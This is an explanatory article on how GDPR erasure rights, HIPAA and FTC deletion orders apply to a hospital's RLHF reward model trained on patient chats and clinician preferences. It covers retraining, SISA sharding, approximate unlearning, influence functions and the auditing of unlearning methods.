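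The right to erasure has five exceptions: freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, research and archiving, and legal claims. Each applies only as far as the hospital needs the data for that purpose. A model trained on 11,997 pairs would be about as good as one trained on 12,000, so the hospital could hardly argue that it needs P-2291's three. To use the research exception, it would also have to show that deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The hospital has a better argument for keeping C-41's feedback, because the study would otherwise lose all its lithium judgments, but that argument would hold only until another psychiatrist had judged the same questions.

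French hospitals generally have to keep medical records for 20 years. If P-2291's chat is part of her record, the hospital keeps that copy, but the duty doesn't cover the copy used for training. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure. Of the 764 controllers that answered their questions, one had applied its longest retention period to all its data.

A hospital can also let people erase their data even when none of the six grounds requires it. In its 2024 Opinion on AI models, the EDPB suggests this as one way to strengthen a claim to a legitimate interest.

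### Deleting the pairs

To delete P-2291's data, the hospital has to remove her messages and the answers to them, which may repeat her details. The clinicians' choices on those pairs then become useless. C-41's request removes less data. The hospital can delete the 200 choices, keep the text, and ask other clinicians to judge the pairs again.

Deleting only the code C-41 and keeping the choices wouldn't anonymise them, because staff at Hospital A know who judged the lithium questions and could still attribute those choices to that person. The EDPB found that many organisations anonymise data instead of deleting it, and that some only mask part of it or replace names with codes, which isn't enough.

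Half of the authorities that reported on their investigations had concerns about back-ups. Editing a back-up isn't always safe, but the hospital can keep a list of deletion requests and reapply them whenever it restores a back-up. Otherwise, P-2291's message could return to the training data when the hospital restores a back-up after a ransomware attack.

Under Article 19, Hospital A must also tell Hospital B about the deletion, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If every pair has its own code, Hospital A can look up P-2291's three codes and send them. A notice that lists only those three would reveal that they belong to one person, so it is better to combine several people's requests in one notice.

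### When the hospital can't find the person

Hospital A can't use Article 11 to refuse requests from P-2291 or C-41 while it has the code file, because the exemption covers only controllers that can't identify the person asking.

But it doesn't have to keep that file just to answer future requests. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) accepts that an organisation may drop identifying details it no longer needs, even if this prevents people from withdrawing consent later, as long as it told them this when they consented. People can also supply information that helps the organisation find their data. P-2291 could quote her message, and a text search would find it, but C-41 probably couldn't remember 200 choices between chatbot answers. Destroying the clinician codes would therefore protect C-41 from some curious colleagues but make it much harder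 to delete C-41's choices.

Marta, P-2291's sister, never had a code. If she asks, the hospital can search the text for her name and the details she gives. It has to be careful with its reply, because confirming that it found something would tell Marta that her sister had written to the chatbot.

### Whether the request covers the weights

According to the CNIL, people can exercise their rights over the training dataset and over any model that isn't anonymous. If the reward model passes the European test for anonymity, the hospital only has to delete the pairs. It can keep using the model but has to train the next one without those pairs. The same would have applied to every model under the Hamburg authority's original view that rights cover a model's inputs and outputs but not the model itself.

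Suppose instead that the weights are personal data, but only because they reveal C-41's view on lithium. Article 17 lets people request the erasure of data about themselves, so C-41's request covers the weights, but P-2291's probably doesn't.

The CNIL also lets a controller refuse a disproportionate request, after weighing the harm to the person against the cost of compliance. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that draws on many public sources and describes public figures' roles correctly. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining would be so expensive. In another, a model for insurers reveals details of one customer's settlement, and the controller must in principle find a solution. Hospital A's reward model is closer to the insurers' model because it is small and uses real people's cases.

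When retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL recommends filters that catch personal data in a system's output. These suit models that write text, but a pooled reward model returns only numbers. Every score it gives an answer about lithium may reflect C-41's opinion, so an effective filter would have to block the scores for all answers about lithium.

To find out whether the weights reveal anything about P-2291, the hospital has to train comparison models without her pairs, and any of these could replace the current model. For a small reward model, deleting a person's influence therefore takes hardly more work than proving that the law doesn't require it.

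### Retraining from scratch

*Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a report for the EDPB, describes retraining as the effective way to carry out erasure. The developer deletes the model, removes the person's data and trains a new one on the remaining data. This works well for small models but becomes very expensive for large ones.

Hospital A's reward model is small enough to retrain after a person's feedback is deleted. Min, Lee and colleagues (*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, 2025) trained reward models on 15,000 pairs each, more than Hospital A has. They started from an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, trained about 42 million added weights, went through the data four times, and needed only one workstation graphics card. If Hospital A trains only a scoring layer of 4,096 weights on a frozen language model, it can save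 the language model's numerical summary of every answer and retrain the layer in minutes.

The CNIL accepts periodic retraining that handles several deletion requests at once, so the hospital doesn't have to retrain after each one. The normal deadline is one month, but the hospital can extend it by two months for complex or numerous requests if it tells the people who made them. After retraining, it should give other users of the model the new version and encourage them to delete the old one.

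Shrishak warns that someone who can query a model before and after a deletion could deduce which data the developer removed. For example, if Hospital B keeps the old weights, it could compare the old and new models' scores for P-2291's message. Combining many deletions in one update makes such deductions harder.

Deletion can also make the model worse for particular patients. Only one patient's pairs mention porphyria, so if she asks for deletion, the model loses everything it learned about her disease from this hospital. Shrishak notes that deletion requests affect minority groups more and recommends checking accuracy for subgroups afterwards.

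### Training in separable parts

SISA, short for Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated, limits how much of a model the developer has to retrain. At Hospital A it could work like this:

1. The hospital divides the 12,000 pairs into ten shards of 1,200, putting all of a patient's pairs in the same shard.
2. It trains a separate reward model on each shard.
3. To score an answer, it averages the ten models' scores.
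4. When P-2291 asks for deletion, it removes her three pairs and retrains only the model for her shard.

The hospital can also divide each shard into slices, add them to the training one at a time, and save the model after each. It can then restart training from the last version saved before it added P-2291's slice.

This reduces the work for one patient by about 90%. The reduction is smaller when the hospital handles several requests together. If ten patients from randomly chosen shards ask for deletion, their requests affect on average 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5 shards. C-41's 200 pairs could be spread over all ten shards, in which case sharding saves no work. The hospital could group the pairs by clinician instead, but one patient's messages might then end up in several shards.

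Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, which can reduce accuracy. For a reward model that one graphics card can retrain, SISA seems more trouble than it is worth. It makes more sense for a company with millions of pairs and frequent deletion requests.

In federated training, later updates depend on all the earlier ones. Shrishak describes FedEraser, a method in which the server stores past updates so it can correct them after a participant leaves. Hospital A's stored updates would reveal C-41's view. If the hospitals use secure aggregation, the server has no individual updates to store.

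### Approximate unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead of retraining. In the simplest method, the developer reverses the training objective and trains for some additional steps to make the deleted person's choices less probable.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied unlearning to reward models in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*. They looked for the preference pairs that had led a policy model to give bad answers, reversed the reward model's training on those pairs, and then fine-tuned the policy model on the new scores. In one dialogue experiment, GPT-4 compared the policy model's answers with those the model gave before feedback training, and rated the policy model's answers better 78.5% of the time with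 unlearning and 68% of the time without it.

They designed their method to improve answers, not to erase data. They preferred it to retraining partly because the same pairs might be useful for other prompts, so they kept the policy model close to its old behaviour wherever its answers were already satisfactory. But a person who asks for erasure wants the influence of their data removed everywhere.

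It is also hard to know when to stop reversing the training. Suppose the reward model gives the safe lithium answer a 99% chance of being preferred, and a model that had never learned from P-2291's pair would give it 73%. If the hospital reverses the training until the figure is 50%, the model no longer distinguishes safe advice from dangerous advice, and the odd score is a sign that somebody deleted this pair. The hospital should stop at 73%, but it only knows that figure if it has retrained the model without that pair.

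Influence functions offer a more precise correction. They estimate how the weights would change if one pair were missing:

θ_without ≈ θ + (1/n) H⁻¹ g

Here θ is the current weights, n is the number of pairs, and g is the rate at which that pair's penalty changes with the weights. The matrix H describes the curvature of the average penalty. An ordinary computer can handle H for a scoring layer of 4,096 weights, where it has about 17 million entries, but for 8 billion weights it would have more than 10¹⁹.

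Min and colleagues therefore used an approximation and compressed the data they stored for each pair from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They used the method to find biased judgments. Human reviewers agreed that 47 of 100 pairs it flagged in a public dataset had the wrong label. Hospital A could use the same method to find the patients and clinicians with the most influence on its model, and run its privacy tests on those people first.

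### Checking that the influence is gone

Certified unlearning methods guarantee mathematically that the adjusted model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained without the deleted data. The parameter ε limits the difference, as in differential privacy.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested both kinds of method on images and on text by Shakespeare. In each run, they added a random half of a set of data batches to the training data, trained a model, and used the unlearning method to remove those batches. They then tried to tell from the final model which batches they had added. If the unlearning worked, they should do no better than chance.

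The auditors did little better than that against certified methods. For methods without a guarantee, including reversed training, they showed that ε often had to be above 50 or 60. Even ε = 8 allows near certainty about whether a person's data was in the training set, so these methods left much of the deleted data's influence in the model. The auditors knew the starting weights and the data order, which an outsider usually wouldn't. They didn't test reward models, but Liu and colleagues' method uses the same kind of reversed training that failed in these tests.

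*Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) found that most approximate unlearning methods did not adequately protect both the deleted and the remaining records. Deleting P-2291's data with such a method could therefore leave other patients more exposed.

Hospital A can't easily prove that an approximate method worked. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, divides the checks into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that compare its weights with the weights of a model that never learned from the data. Comparing weights requires the retraining the hospital wanted to avoid. The usual behavioural check is a membership test, which Shrishak considers unreliable. A well-trained model may resist such tests even before unlearning, so finding no trace of the data afterwards doesn't show that the unlearning did anything. Because training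 on entirely different data can produce similar weights, the weights alone can't show which data a model learned from. An authority would also need records of how the hospital trained it.

These problems mostly disappear if Hospital A trains only a scoring layer. With a penalty on large weights, the training problem then has a single best solution, guaranteed by a mathematical property that most certified methods need. Retraining to completion therefore gives the same weights every time, so any difference between the models with and without P-2291 comes from her data. But retraining the layer takes so little compute that the hospital has little reason to use any other deletion method.

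### The policy model

Replacing the reward model doesn't change the policy model. If the chatbot uses the reward model only to choose among several drafts, replacing it ends C-41's influence immediately. But if the hospital trained the policy model on the old scores, the chatbot may still tell pregnant patients to stop lithium because C-41 thought they should.

C-41's right to demand a change depends on whether the policy model is personal data about C-41. A manager who knows that C-41 judged the lithium questions could ask the chatbot about lithium and draw conclusions about C-41. These would be less certain than conclusions drawn from the reward model, because the chatbot also learned about lithium from medical texts. The hospital could test how much the chatbot reveals about C-41 by comparing it with one trained on scores from the new reward model.

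Pappu and colleagues' code-completion experiments suggest that P-2291's words are unlikely to have reached the policy model through the reward model's scores alone. If the hospital also used her messages as prompts, it has to delete them from the prompt set too, and the policy model may have learned from them directly.

Retraining the policy model takes much more work than retraining the reward model. Four passes through Hospital A's pairs require the reward model to process 96,000 answers. A training run like the one at Sword Health requires the policy model to generate 102,400 replies, which takes far longer because it produces each reply piece by piece, and the reward model then has to score them all. Afterwards the hospital has to check again that the chatbot gives safe advice.

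Liu and colleagues also say that full retraining takes a lot of computation, and that developers can't simply unlearn the pairs from the policy model because each pair records a comparison, while the policy model writes one answer at a time. They propose continuing to train the old policy model with the new reward model. This takes less computation, but it starts from weights that C-41 has already influenced, and nobody seems to have measured how much of a deleted rater's influence survives. To be sure of removing it, Hospital A has to go back to the language model as it was before the feedback training. A hospital that expects many deletion requests could avoid this by using the reward model only to choose among the language model's drafts.

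### Models trained unlawfully

The example so far assumes that Hospital A was allowed to train the model and only had to respond to later requests. The 2024 EDPB Opinion also considers developers that had no legal ground for the training. Authorities can fine them, restrict the processing, or order them to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, authorities can order them to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, as long as this is proportionate. Authorities may take into account that the developer could retrain the model instead.

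The Opinion distinguishes three scenarios:

1. **The developer keeps using a model that contains personal data.** Authorities decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If the developer relies on a legitimate interest, the unlawful training counts against it.
2. **Another organisation uses a model that contains personal data.** That organisation must make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model lawfully.
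3. **The developer makes the model anonymous before anybody uses it.** The GDPR then doesn't apply to operating the model, and the unlawful training doesn't affect later use. Authorities can still act against the original training, and the developer has to prove that the model is anonymous.

If Hospital B receives a reward model that contains personal data, it should find out where the pairs came from, whether they were obtained through a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The greater the risk to the people in the data, the more thorough the check has to be. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but Hospital B can't treat this as proof. It would also be sensible to ask which legal ground and health-data exception Hospital A relied on, and whether any deletion requests are outstanding.

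The rule for anonymous models gives developers a reason to anonymise, but it also means that a company could take patients' messages without permission and still benefit from the model it trained on them. The Opinion allows stricter national rules and mentions an Italian rule that bans the use of data processed in breach of data protection law.

### HIPAA and the FTC's deletion orders

In Ohio, P-2291 can ask the hospital to correct her record, but HIPAA gives her no general right to have it erased. If she authorised the use of her messages for training, she can revoke that authorisation in writing, except where the hospital has already relied on it. The hospital then has to stop collecting her messages for training, but it can keep the model it has already trained. If it trained the model as part of its own quality improvement, it needed no authorisation, so she has nothing to revoke.

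Withdrawing consent under the GDPR doesn't make earlier training unlawful either, but the French hospital needs a legal ground for as long as it keeps personal data, including any in the weights.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models. The photo app Everalbum used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without proper consent. Its settlement with the FTC gave it 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the illegally collected data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). In January 2022 the company confirmed that it had done so. The FTC used the same remedy against WW and Kurbo over a weight-loss app for children, against the education company Edmodo, and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its shops.

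The FTC based these orders on how the companies had obtained the data, so none of them depended on whether a model is personal information. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote, in a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum, that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". By that reasoning, a company would have to destroy even a perfectly anonymous reward model, whereas the EDPB would let others keep using it.

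The remedy depends on the FTC's willingness to use it, which has weakened. In March 2026 the dating site OkCupid settled an FTC case about giving users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement requires no deletion, and on the same day Commissioner Mark Meador said people view deletion orders as "more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, still deleted the 3 million photos and the facial-recognition models trained on them (Reuters, *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026). It certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, 2026).

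The FTC can order a company that obtained its data deceptively to destroy the model's weights, whether or not they are personal data. This remedy does much less for patients like P-2291, because the FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, not on one person's request, and most non-profit hospitals are outside its jurisdiction. If a hospital used her messages lawfully and she later changes her mind, no American regulator is likely to order it to retrain the model. In France, her right to have her influence removed from the model still depends on whether the weights are personal data about her.
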